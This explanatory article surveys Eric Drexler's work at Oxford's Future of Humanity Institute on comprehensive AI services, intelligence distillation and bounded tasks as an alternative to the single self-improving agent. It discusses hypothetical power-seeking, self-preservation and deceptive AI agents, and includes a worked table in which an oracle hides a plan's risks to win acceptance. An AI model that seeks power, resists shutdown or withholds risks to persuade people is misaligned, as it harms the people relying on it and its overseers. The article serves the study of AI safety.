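# Eric Drexler's work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute: AI services, quasilinguistic neural representations and open agencies

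## The single-agent picture of superintelligence and Drexler's place at Oxford

Eric Drexler is an American engineer who became known for proposing molecular nanotechnology and turned to artificial intelligence (AI) while working in Oxford. From 2011 he was affiliated on varying terms with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small research group at the university that studied risks to civilisation as a whole. Between 2015 and 2023 he argued that very capable AI need not be a single system with its own goals, because people could obtain the same abilities from a growing range of AI services. A service here is any system, or combination of systems, identified by its task rather than its construction. He later proposed a language in which machines could store and share knowledge, and a way to divide planning, judging and acting among separate systems while people choose among the options.

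When Drexler began his work, most writers on the dangers of advanced AI, unlike him, pictured a single agent that improves itself until nobody can stop it. The best-known version came from his own institute.

### The picture he opposed

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good published an argument that later writers took as a starting point. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would also design better machines, which would then design even better ones. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Similar ideas were already circulating. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, point to a remark by John von Neumann, published in 1958, about a coming "singularity".

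Good's reasoning does not require the machine to have goals. Later authors added goals to the argument, above all Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom uses the word "superintelligence" to mean an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field.

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and picks actions to bring about a goal. A chess program that picks moves to win is a simple example. Many researchers built agency into the definition of intelligence. Everitt and colleagues adopt Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, which says that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under that definition, a system without goals has no intelligence to measure, and Drexler came to regard this framing as a mistake.

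A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes that the agent prefers. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action and *o* ranges over its possible outcomes. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it ends up with. If it is offered a choice between 100 paperclips for certain and a gamble with equal chances of 300 and none, it takes the gamble, because the gamble's expected utility is 150.

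The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A highly intelligent machine might have the goal of computing the digits of π and never reject it as pointless. Everitt and colleagues compare the thesis with David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot generate them. If the thesis is right, systems will not acquire good goals just by becoming more capable, so designers have to build those goals in.

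Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same intermediate things: resources, power, its own survival, and the preservation of its goals. The machine that computes π can calculate more digits if it has more computers, and it can't continue if somebody switches it off. The thesis has exceptions. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that might rewrite its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it.

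Self-improvement is also a convergent goal, which connects the single-agent picture to Good's intelligence explosion. An AI about as able as its designers has a reason to improve itself, whatever its purpose, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Bostrom thought that such a system might think up to a million times faster than a person, which would let it do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. Its goals would then matter enormously, and under the orthogonality thesis there is no assurance that they would be benign. Everitt and colleagues expect that when two agents of very unequal intelligence pursue conflicting goals in a shared world, the more intelligent one will typically succeed and the other will fail.

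Some critics doubted that AI would improve as quickly as this story assumes. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argued in 2016 that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable, since a dog that thinks faster still loses to a decent human at chess, and self-improvement may run into diminishing returns. Drexler (2019), by contrast, expected in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI would accelerate AI research, perhaps very strongly, but disputed that the acceleration had to take place inside one agent.

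Drexler gave the opposing view its clearest label only in 2023, in a post on what he named open agencies. In the unitary-agent model, he wrote, "a potentially dominant agent both plans and acts to achieve its goals". The agent's goals are internal and by default include seeking power. Its plans are also internal, and people may be unable to read them. The agent carries out these plans itself, against opposition if necessary, so its supposed controllers face a powerful and possibly deceptive agent. Drexler thought safety proposals in this tradition followed the same model by calling, openly or tacitly, for another dominant agent (or a collective equivalent to one), this time with the right goals and enough power to suppress its rivals everywhere.

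This summary comes from an opponent and simplifies the literature. Bostrom co-wrote a 2012 paper on "oracle" AIs, which only answer questions, and his 2014 book also discussed AI that works as a specialised tool. According to Everitt and colleagues, he worried that competing organisations might be unable to resist turning a tool into an agent, because the more tasks people hand to it, the more it can help them. Still, Drexler was right about the field's main focus. In 2018 Everitt and colleagues placed his position, which they knew from private communication the year before, in a short subsection of "alternate views".

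### Some machine-learning terms

A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a new number to the next layer. For example, a network might take in the pixels of a photograph and output the probability that it shows a cat. Large networks have billions of weights. Nobody chooses these by hand, and a person cannot tell what the network can do just by looking at them, so engineers call such networks opaque. In 2019, Drexler accepted that they might remain opaque.

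Training sets the weights. A training program gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for a very large number of examples. In reinforcement learning, the program uses a scoring rule to rate what the network does, instead of comparing it with a correct answer, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers commonly fix the weights once training ends, so a system can do its work without learning more from it. Drexler relied heavily on this separation between learning a skill and using it.

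A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it estimates which word or word fragment comes next, and it can write whole pages by repeating this step. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. In 2023, Drexler described large language models as systems that respond to prompts with varied outputs, most of which people discard, and he did not regard such models as goal-seeking agents. But he added in the same post that a language model can play a character that pursues goals, and can become an agent in practice by doing so.

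An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, an image or a concept, with similar things having similar lists. In a toy version with two numbers, "dog" might be (0.9, 0.2), "puppy" (0.8, 0.3) and "invoice" (0.1, 0.9). The first two are close together and the third is far from both. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which networks learn through training. A search program can use them to match a question about dogs with a passage that mentions only puppies. Drexler used embeddings in 2019 to match tasks to AI services and in 2021 as the vocabulary of his language for machines.

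### The institute and Drexler's posts there

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, initially for only three years, with money from James Martin, a donor to Oxford. The most detailed history is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Sandberg (2024), a long-serving member who warns that it is neither complete nor unbiased. In its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director, and much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central to the institute's work around 2011. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. He circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011. After the book's success, the institute's income rose substantially, and shortly before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff.

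Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which the Future of Humanity Institute belonged, froze the institute's fundraising and hiring starting in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew its remaining contracts. According to the institute, it closed on 16 April 2024.

Drexler joined in 2011, according to Sandberg, and in May 2012 he debated the limits of technological progress with Bostrom and the physicist David Deutsch at a research seminar. Sources differ on his formal position in those years. The Oxford Martin School set up a separate programme in 2011 and funded it until 2015 (*The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*). Drexler gave the programme's inaugural lecture, which the school posted as *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013). The foundation now named Coefficient Giving interviewed him in October 2014 and January 2015, and it gave his title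 as academic visitor to the programme in both *Eric Drexler, Academic Visitor* (2014) and its 2015 notice. The Future of Humanity Institute called him its own academic visitor when it announced a January lecture on his 2013 book *Radical Abundance*. These descriptions can be reconciled because the Martin School's programme also funded the institute, and Bostrom's book counts among the output of both. OxTalks, the university's lecture listing, still gave Drexler's affiliation as the Martin School for a talk in January 2016.

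At or around that time, Drexler held a firmer post. An undated biography, *Eric Drexler*, on a website of the effective altruism movement describes him as Senior Research Fellow for the Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at the institute. The 2019 report, *Reframing superintelligence*, appeared under the institute's name, and Oxford's archive record lists him in the Philosophy Faculty.

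Drexler's 2023 post on open agencies gives his affiliation as "Centre for the Governance of AI, University of Oxford", although the centre (GovAI) was no longer part of the university. It had begun in 2017 as a programme inside FHI and became an independent organisation when it left the university in 2021. FHI was still open in 2023, and Drexler may have kept some tie to it, but he did not name it in the post. The open-agency proposal continues his work at FHI, but calling it an FHI publication would go too far. He has since moved to the research organisation RAND Europe, where he is again Senior Research Fellow. GovAI's *Eric Drexler* page lists him as an affiliate, and in *About the Author* he describes himself as an adviser to the centre.

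### The texts, 2015 to 2023

The Future of Humanity Institute kept a series of technical reports for papers that its *Archived Papers* describes as "too brief, technical, or far from the mainstream interest" for a journal. Drexler's three numbered AI reports all belong to that series.

- 2015: *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (report 2015-3) explores how people might gain safe access to superintelligent problem-solving, with a theoretical idea for keeping AI systems specialised.
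- 2016 to 2018: a series of Google Docs, which Drexler shared with AI safety researchers, contains most of what he later published as his main report.
- 2019: *Reframing Superintelligence* (report 2019-1) presents comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model in which general intelligence is an expanding set of services that includes the service of developing new ones.
- 2021: *Language for Intelligent Machines: A Prospectus*, outside the numbered series, takes up the idea of a language made for machines.
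- 2021: *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines* (report 2021-3) sets out quasilinguistic neural representations, which are graphs whose nodes carry embeddings and which serve machines as words and syntax serve people.
- 2023: the post on open agencies proposes that separate systems put forward plans, judge them, carry them out and monitor the results, with people making the choices.

The 2019 report is by far the longest of these and the one critics mostly replied to. Drexler says in the preface that he wrote the text as Google Docs, which he released between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. In some sections he responds directly to Bostrom's book. He says he wrote the report because of a growing gap between models that equate advanced AI with powerful agents and the AI that laboratories were actually producing, in which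 agency looked optional.

The result is more a collection than a treatise, with forty numbered sections that share a framework but overlap a good deal. Drexler edited the table of contents, which consists mostly of declarative sentences, to read as an overview. He apologises for making only a modest effort to harmonise his descriptions of basic concepts, which shifted over the two years, for making little effort to credit earlier work, and for assuming that readers knew the debates of 2016 to 2018. Because the descriptions vary, a newcomer can find the same claim in two or three slightly different forms, and a critic can sometimes attack one while a defender points to another. Drexler finished the report just before large language models transformed the field, and his leading example of a service that could be superintelligent and still safe is machine translation.

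## What Drexler brought from nanotechnology and systems engineering

Drexler worried about AI long before he came to Oxford. He traced his concern to about 1977, when he began to study advanced molecular technologies (Drexler 2015, *MDL Intelligence Distillation*). Around 1990 he discussed it with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who chaired his doctoral committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Minsky remarked that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that a machine trying to play perfect chess might have the subgoal of turning the universe's resources into computers. This idea was later named instrumental convergence. Drexler outlined some strategies for managing untrustworthy AI systems, and Minsky suggested that he write them up, but Drexler put it off.

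Drexler finally wrote them up in 2015, thanking Minsky and the computer scientist Mark Miller for early conversations that shaped the work. By then he had spent decades designing molecular machines on paper, and he and Miller had worked out how a large software system might run as a market.

### Engineering without an artificial person

Drexler's first book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), is mainly about machines that build things atom by atom, but it also covers AI. It distinguishes technical AI, which would solve engineering problems, from social AI, which would deal with people and might pass for one in conversation. A program can improve the design of a pump without understanding jokes or wanting anything for itself. Drexler therefore thought that automated engineering could arrive without an artificial person, and he expected it to greatly speed up technological progress.

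He also considered how people could come to trust complicated systems, and recommended combining redundancy with diverse designs. Redundancy means that several components do the same job. If three computers each fail one time in a hundred, and their failures are independent, all three fail together only one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if all three run the same program, a single bug can stop them all. Engineers can reduce this danger by having separate teams write the programs. In 2015 Drexler asked which AI safety measures fail independently, so that their benefits multiply, and which share a common way of failing. His later argument that AI systems can check one another without colluding depends on the answer.

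Drexler's technical work on nanotechnology followed a method he calls exploratory engineering. The engineer studies machines that physical law permits but that nobody yet has the tools to build. Since there is nothing to test, the engineer relies on well-understood physics and leaves wide margins for error. In his doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), Drexler assembled the analytical tools for modelling moving parts a few nanometres across, then used them to design systems for computing and manufacturing. The thesis became *Nanosystems* (1992), a graduate-level book.

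A study of this kind can establish that a capability is possible, but it cannot predict which design people will choose, or when. In *Radical Abundance* (2013) Drexler explained the method to general readers by contrasting science with engineering. A scientist wants the one theory that fits the facts, while an engineer starts from a purpose and needs only one design that works. For a complex product, engineers divide the requirements among subsystems, and divide those again until each part is a job for one specialist team. Each team can then build and test its part without knowing how the others work inside.

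Both habits reappear in the 2019 report. Drexler argued that modular systems are easier to understand and predict than undifferentiated ones. He also argued that the kind of knowledge future AI developers will have is easier to foresee than its content. For example, he expected developers to see small surprises from a class of AI systems before enormous ones, just as small aircraft crashed before large ones did. He allowed for one serious exception, in which computers are already powerful enough for broadly superhuman performance when someone finds the right software. Change could then be faster than anything in the history of engineering.

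Exploratory engineering can't predict whether people will build what it shows to be possible, and this weakness matters more for AI than for molecular machines. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a review of *Radical Abundance* on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepted that physical law allows the manufacturing Drexler described. But he complained that Drexler improvised his social reasoning and seemed mostly unaware that social science had anything to offer. Molecular technology has advanced since the 1980s, but not in the way Drexler proposed. Similarly, even if a design study shows that people could get everything they want from AI services, it can't settle whether companies and governments will be content with services, because that depends on their incentives.

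### Programs that trade

In 1988 Drexler, then at MIT, and Miller, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, published three papers on what they called agoric systems, after the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed that programs should buy computing resources and services from one another. Early programmers could plan everything inside a small machine, much as one person can run a household. Miller and Drexler thought computer systems were becoming too large and varied for that, because the relevant knowledge was spread among thousands of programmers.

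The traders in their market are "objects", which can be anything from a few lines of code to a large running database, as long as they communicate with each other by sending messages. The system encapsulates each object, so no other object can read or alter its contents. Object A can contact object B only if A's creator gave A access at the start, another object that already had access passed it to A, or A created B. Each object must pay for the memory and processor time it uses, so a wasteful object harms only itself and its customers.

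Miller and Drexler observed that almost any programming language can compute the same functions as any other, but that languages differ completely in how secure they are. They held that security depends on what components cannot do. Adding software on top of an insecure system cannot remove abilities from the system underneath. Drexler later thought about AI in much the same way, asking what information and resources a component lacks as well as how clever it is.

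Prices coordinate the objects. One of the paper's examples concerns a result that other programs keep requesting. An object can store the result or compute it afresh each time, and it should store it when

storage cost per hour < requests per hour × cost of recomputing

An object might pay 3 units an hour to store a result, or 1 unit each time it recomputes it. If it receives five requests an hour, storing is cheaper, at 3 units against 5. If other programs bid the price of memory up to 6, the object should delete the result and free the space. It needs no information about those programs beyond the price. Drexler and Miller worked out an auction for processor time and a system of negotiation for storage in a companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (1988).

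Simple objects could leave such bargaining to specialised "business agents". A program that needs a lookup table, for instance, would describe its needs to an agent rather than name a particular kind of table. The agent would supply a suitable table and might later replace it with a better one, even one invented after the program started running. The customer specifies a task and leaves the construction to the supplier, which is also how Drexler defined an AI service three decades later. The paper also describes an engineering service in which the user's machine displays and edits designs while remote programs model them and suggest improvements.

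Miller and Drexler expected small programs to form "firms" rather than trade everything, because negotiation and accounting have costs. Human economies contain firms as well as markets for the same reason.

In the passage closest to Drexler's later work, Miller and Drexler argued that human society may be the most intelligent system known, since people with different skills, coordinated by markets, achieve things that would make an individual a "super-human supergenius". Yet society as a whole typically has no goals. They proposed to measure its intelligence by how well it achieves goals that individuals set, using resources that individuals provide, much as a test-giver measures a person's intelligence. On this view, a system can be highly intelligent without a will of its own. The 2019 report applies the same idea to AI to explain how a collection of services could together provide general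 capability.

There was little evidence for agoric systems, as the authors knew. They cited laboratory auctions in which people who could exchange only bids and acceptances quickly reached the prices that economic theory predicts. They also cited software traders that did about as well with simple decision rules. These experiments support the claim that simple programs can take part in a market, but they have no bearing on whether a market of very capable programs would stay under human control.

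The trading programs are also less constrained than Drexler's later services. Each one tries to increase its revenue. Miller and Drexler imagined programs that notice a need for new hardware, lease room for it and buy it as an investment, and programs that hire people to solve problems for them. A program that acquires property and employs staff is close to what Bostrom later feared. The 1988 paper therefore supplied the specialised, enclosed components of the services model, but not its emphasis on bounded tasks, which have a limited result and use limited resources and time.

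### Factories in place of replicators

Drexler later changed his mind about how molecular manufacturing should work. In *Engines of Creation* he had proposed the assembler, a microscopic machine that could build many things, including copies of itself. Self-copying was attractive because the number of machines would grow quickly. If every machine makes one copy a day, a single machine becomes more than a thousand in ten days and more than a billion in thirty. This rapid growth also led to the fear of "grey goo", in which escaped replicators consume the living world.

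Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and Drexler answered the fear of runaway replicators in "Safe exponential manufacturing", a paper in *Nanotechnology*. *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, explains that he first concentrated on self-replication because his early proposals followed a biological model, and living things reproduce. He later concluded that tiny self-replicating machines would be needlessly inefficient and complicated.

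The replacement was a desktop factory. Fixed molecular machines inside it make nanoscale blocks, and other machines join these into larger and larger parts until the product is finished. Ralph Merkle developed this architecture and called it convergent assembly. A machine removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. It could not move about, live off natural resources or mutate. Manufacturing capacity can still grow exponentially, because factories can make the parts of more factories, but no component inside them reproduces itself.

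Drexler's shift to the new approach was less clear-cut than the press release suggests by dating it to *Nanosystems* in 1992. According to Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he offered two manufacturing designs in the early 1990s, and one of them still relied on a self-replicating unit.

His later view of AI has a similar structure. He replaced the single self-improving agent with research automation, in which AI systems take over AI research and development tasks step by step. As with the factory, the process grows as a whole, and its parts still depend on it.

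This comparison is not an account of how Drexler reached his view of AI. He came close to making the comparison himself in 2019, when he complained that studies of AI prospects had often made tacitly biological assumptions and insisted that engineering differs profoundly from evolution.

The comparison also shows where the argument is harder to make for AI. An engineer can specify a molecular conveyor belt completely and check that it has no means of feeding itself. Nobody can inspect a large neural network in that way, and a network trained for one task may be able to do others. Software is also easy to copy and to connect to other software, whereas a part removed from a nanofactory does nothing on its own.

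Even for nanotechnology, Phoenix and Drexler thought safe factories would not rule out dangerous replicators. They expected such replicators to be very difficult to build and people to have little incentive to build them, but they still called for a ban. They considered weapons a more serious problem because weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment.

### Intelligence distillation

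In his 2015 report, Drexler applied this way of thinking to superintelligence. He deliberately chose a hard case, in which AI systems are capable of rapid, open-ended recursive improvement and nobody understands what they contain. People will use them anyway because the rewards are so large, and no one has a full solution to the problem of controlling superintelligent agents. Drexler looked for an interim method that would let people use superintelligent problem-solvers safely, perhaps to work on the control problem itself.

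His method depends on separating the ability to learn from knowledge. A newborn knows no words but can learn any language. Similarly, Drexler wanted a system with superhuman learning ability that starts with almost no knowledge of the world, so that people can decide what to teach it.

To get such a learner, he proposed to select for compactness. The minimum description length (MDL) of something is the length of the shortest description that fully specifies it. A million zeros have a very short description, while a million random digits have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. Drexler began with a general operation in which one AI rewrites another:

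Improve(base AI, object AI, metric) → new AI

The metric defines what counts as an improvement. Developers would normally ask for a more capable system. Drexler asked for the smallest system that can still learn. If L(S) is the description length of a system S, and P(S) is its performance on a set of tests after suitable teaching, the task is to

minimise L(S), subject to P(S) ≥ the required level

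Suppose that three candidates have descriptions of 50, 8 and 2 megabytes. After the same lessons, the two larger ones pass every test and the smallest fails. The process keeps the 8-megabyte system. (Developers today mostly use "distillation" for something else, namely training a small model to imitate a large one, which passes knowledge on instead of removing it.)

Because the tests come after the teaching, a system gains nothing by storing what the lessons will cover, and storing it adds to the system's length. Vocabulary, for example, takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach. No learner, however intelligent, could deduce it without information about the language, which might be Chinese, English or Klingon. The same is true of history, most of biology, and facts that depend on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. Drexler expected the distilled learner to keep mainly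 the kind of knowledge found in mathematics, logic and computer science.

He thought that hostile plans would disappear for the same reason. A specific plan for acting in the outside world must contain many facts about that world, which a general learner does not need. Even if a scheming system hid its plan inside machinery that the tests require, Drexler argued, the distillation process could build new, compact machinery to do the same work, and people can discard a needlessly complex structure without understanding it.

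That answer depends on the system doing the rewriting. If the initial AI already pursues goals of its own, it might produce a learner that serves them. Drexler assumed that it does not, because he expected the capacity for recursive improvement to appear before strongly dangerous agency. If that assumption is wrong, developers could return to a saved copy from an earlier, harmless stage and repeat the development along another path, with distillation steps on the way. They would have to recognise which stage was harmless without being able to read the systems' contents.

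Developers first give a distilled learner general lessons in how to learn. They then make several copies and teach each one a single specialty from a curriculum that people have checked, a practice Drexler called knowledge metering. One copy might learn to prove theorems, while another might learn to solve the structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems of hypersonic aircraft without learning anything about language or politics. Developers can then distil each specialist again to remove whatever its task does not require, which can include its ability to learn.

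The tasks could still reveal information about the world. Drexler therefore proposed returning a specialist to the same saved state before each task, so that it cannot accumulate knowledge across tasks. Developers who want it to build on past work can keep selected results, such as theorems or circuit designs, in a compact form.

Specialists this narrow are of little use alone, so Drexler combined them. His main example is an engineering system. A "chat-and-sketch bot" discusses requirements with the user, and another specialist turns them into a formal physical description. Design generators propose solutions, and design evaluators test them using a separate simulation service. A curator stores designs that are new and good enough in a catalogue, which the generators can search later. The system accumulates experience in this catalogue, while the specialists themselves don't change. The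 components that talk to people have only the engineering knowledge that conversation requires, and they take no part in the design work.

Drexler did not present this as a guarantee. He conceded that somebody could combine safe specialists into a system with "effectively unconstrained superintelligent capabilities". Everitt and colleagues later similarly argued that a system of specialised tools might acquire the properties of an agent even if none of its components has them. Drexler also saw no sharp line between designing a circuit and planning a strategy, since both involve finding means to an end. He was unsure how much a specialist could infer from what it was taught, and thought this might be extraordinarily hard to judge for everyday knowledge of the world. He also left open how to measure description length in practice.

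The proposal also assumes that developers can separate general ability from knowledge of the world without giving up too much. Drexler pointed to the deep learning of his day, in which a compact program became useful only after training on gigabytes of data. Later large language models fit the proposal less well. They also start from compact programs, but they acquire their general skills from enormous amounts of text, including the history, politics and psychology that a metered curriculum would leave out. Nobody has shown that developers could remove that knowledge and keep the full range of skills.

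Drexler returned to the proposal in section 30 of the 2019 report, as a way for risky AI to help people develop safe AI. By then he relied much less on withholding information from AI systems. Translation programs already learned from open-ended collections of text, and Drexler argued that extensive knowledge of the world could make them better translators without making them unsafe. He kept limits on information as one method of control, but he now allowed a service almost any knowledge as long as its task was bounded.

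## Why bounded services were said not to add up to a dangerous agent

Drexler's argument that AI services can be safe depends on their tasks being bounded. Sotala's (2020) examples of bounded services, in an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, include a superintelligent translator and a reinforcement-learning agent that works in separate episodes and starts afresh each time. Drexler did not object to agents that do a limited job and then stop.

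It is easy to believe that one AI translator will not try to seize power, but harder to be sure of this when thousands of services work together and some design the others. Drexler gave several arguments that such a collection need not become the unitary agent Bostrom feared, and proposed practical measures to support them. He also conceded a number of dangers.

### Rational parts without a common goal

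According to Drexler, people in informal discussions of AI safety widely assumed that a system made of rational agents can, or even must, be treated as one larger agent. He thought the case for this extraordinarily weak. His reply begins with a theorem that John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses among gambles and meets four conditions:

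- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble in which A is one of the prizes to the same gamble with B in A's place.

An agent that meets all four chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

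Drexler accepted these conditions as a reasonable standard for a single service, but argued that they are very easy to meet. An agent breaks them only if no possible utility function fits its choices. An agent that never acts, acts only once, or values all outcomes equally therefore meets them. So does a fixed function, such as a program that translates sentences. More knowledge improves the program's translations without giving it any plans for the world. Drexler imagined a car that steers with the help of a superintelligent predictor of what people would approve of, but whose only goal is to reach the address the passenger chose.

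The second half of the argument concerns groups. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and a group may make choices that no single utility function can explain. Suppose two services jointly manage a delivery plan. One scores plans for speed and the other for economy, and the system replaces its current plan only if both scores rise.

| Plan | Speed | Economy |
|---|---|---|
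| X | 9 | 2 |
| Y | 3 | 8 |
| Z | 10 | 3 |

If the system has plan X, it rejects Y because Y is slower. If it has Y, it rejects X because X is less economical. Suppose a single utility function U explains these choices, so that the system switches when, and only when, U rises. Then X and Y must have equal utility. But a system with plan X accepts Z, which is better on both scores, so U(Z) is greater than U(X). A system with plan Y rejects Z, because economy would fall from 8 to 3, so U(Z) is no greater than U(Y). No three numbers can satisfy all these conditions. The pair of services therefore has no complete ranking of the plans, even though each service's own preferences are consistent.

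Drexler also had a simpler objection. A client who uses several services can put the same question to two competing ones, or ask one to criticise another's proposal. If we model the whole group as a single agent, we assume that the client can't do this.

The argument shows that a system of services need not be a utility maximiser, but a system can be dangerous without being one. An army whose generals disagree may have no consistent ranking of outcomes and still destroy a city. Fitting a utility function is also weak evidence that a system is dangerous. If we let utility depend on the starting plan as well as the final one, some function fits the delivery system, just as some function fits a machine that does nothing.

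The two delivery services could also act much like a single agent maximising a weighted sum of their scores if they bargained over all their future choices at once and secured every possible mutual gain. Drexler pointed out that groups of rational agents often fail to reach such bargains, and that fixed functions can't negotiate. He addressed deliberate collusion among more flexible systems in a separate argument.

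He also conceded that people could combine services into a unitary agent, and that one might emerge unintentionally, since evolution produced powerful agents from lesser cognitive systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), he reviewed his 2019 report in light of large language models (LLMs). He thought the abstract point still held, but called the new evidence "far from reassuring". A model that can imitate many kinds of people could readily attempt the worst behaviour of an agent, whatever rational choice theory implies.

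### Bounded goals and the limits of instrumental convergence

Drexler drew a hopeful conclusion from the orthogonality thesis, which is usually cited as a warning that a superintelligent machine might have terrible goals. If nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal, then a superintelligent system can have a goal of limited scope and duration. A system with such a goal would waste resources by seeking power or ensuring its own survival, so instrumental convergence does not follow from intelligence alone. Drexler noted that Bostrom had been careful to claim only that a wide range of final goals lead to the convergent subgoals, and had tied those subgoals to goals that concern the future.

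Suppose a system has two seconds to translate a sentence on the computer it already has. Acquiring another computer would not help, because that might take an hour. A system told to translate as many sentences as possible, forever, would benefit from spending that hour, even if the two systems were equally intelligent.

A goal can be narrow without being bounded. Minsky's perfect chess player, which Drexler mentions, has a narrow goal but no limit on time or hardware. A bounded task must limit time, resources and side effects, and those limits must shape what the system actually pursues. The orthogonality thesis implies that a system with bounded goals is possible, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one.

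Drexler argued that practical tasks are naturally bounded or easy to bound. Developing a system and using it to provide a service are separate tasks, as are finding out what users want, choosing and configuring systems, supplying them with resources, checking their work and upgrading them. Each must be finished without undue cost or delay. He found it difficult to think of a bounded human goal that something other than bounded services would serve better. His point does not cover people whose goals are open-ended, such as making as much money as possible.

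Even if every task is bounded, the system as a whole still tends towards the convergent goals. Useful software stays in use, security services protect it against tampering, research improves it, and successful services earn more resources. Drexler called these tendencies tropisms, the biological term for growth like that of a plant towards light. The world economy already shows all of them, and Drexler thought that calling them the economy's "will" might sometimes be useful but would not make the economy an agent. He also rejected the argument that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent to pursue these goals. He considered it circular, because only a system that was already an agent would do so for that reason.

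The distinction between a tropism and a will matters less to people harmed by the result, since a process can use up what they need even if nobody and nothing intends it. Drexler took this possibility more seriously in his 2023 review, which said that Darwinian pressures encourage agent-like tendencies and that AI can evolve quickly. He also noted the "strange twist" that a language model has no goals of its own but, depending on the prompt, may play a system with a bounded goal or one that plans world conquest.

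### Optimisation as a constraint

Writers on AI risk often treat "optimisation power" as a source of danger, because a system that searches harder for the best way to reach its goal may find more extreme methods. Drexler thought this was true of open-ended goals with weak limits on resources, but he expected stronger optimisation to reduce the danger when a task was bounded and resource use was penalised. Engineers who optimise a design for one purpose sacrifice others, which is why a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers.

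The idea is to choose systems by a score of roughly this form:

score = quality of result − a × resources used − b × side effects

Developers choose the weights *a* and *b*, and can make computing count for more than its market price simply to force the system to be smaller. Suppose two translation systems both reach a quality of 80, but one uses 10 units of computing and the other uses 16 because it also contains machinery for long-range planning. With *a* set to 1 and no side effects, they score 70 and 64, so the planner loses. Stronger optimisation removes such surplus more thoroughly, and Drexler joked that the surviving components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The method can also remove the means of carrying out harmful plans that nobody has thought of. It resembles his intelligence distillation of 2015, except that it counts the resources needed to run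 the system as well as those needed to describe it.

Drexler added that optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. A system that designs translators must deliver a design in a reasonable time with the machines it has. The same is true of a system that designs translator-designers, so no stage requires open-ended activity in the outside world.

This assumes that the unwanted abilities contribute nothing to the task. If the planning machinery raises the quality of translation from 80 to 90, the second translator scores 74 and wins. Drexler wrote in 2019 that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. In the 2023 review he acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single general technology now translated, held conversations, answered medical questions and wrote code. He replied that developers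 adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts, which makes them cheaper and more reliable. But a prompt doesn't remove abilities from the model. Drexler also saw that cheaper and more capable models attract more demand, so their total resource use and their effects on the world can grow even as each model becomes more efficient.

### Advice that gains nothing from persuasion

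Bostrom had worried that a question-answering oracle could act on the world through the people who follow its advice. Drexler agreed that this would happen if developers optimised the oracle for results. Advice has results only if somebody follows it, so optimising for results favours advice that people find irresistible, possibly because it distorts the costs and risks. Drexler proposed instead judging advice by the results it would have if the client followed it.

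Suppose plan A is worth 100 to a client, plan B is worth 60, and rejecting the advice is worth nothing. Plan A has frightening risks, which its value of 100 already accounts for. If the oracle states those risks honestly, most clients reject plan A.

| | Optimised for results | Optimised for results if followed |
|---|---|---|
| What the oracle maximises | chance of acceptance × value of plan | value of plan |
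| Plan A, risks stated | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 100 |
| Plan A, risks hidden | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 100 |
| Plan B, risks stated | 0.9 × 60 = 54 | 60 |

Under the first objective, the best advice is plan A with its risks hidden. Under the second, hiding the risks gains nothing, because the value of an action does not depend on how likely the client is to take it.

In the table, the second objective also rates the honest and dishonest versions of plan A equally. It removes a motive to deceive, but developers still need another way to reward accuracy. They also need to estimate what each plan is worth, and records of past clients can mislead them. If the clients who accepted a plan were already better off than those who refused it, the plan will look better than it is. Drexler warned that the second objective does not prevent a plan from meeting a request in some perverse way. To avoid such plans, the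 client depends on the quality of the plans and of the assessments that come with them.

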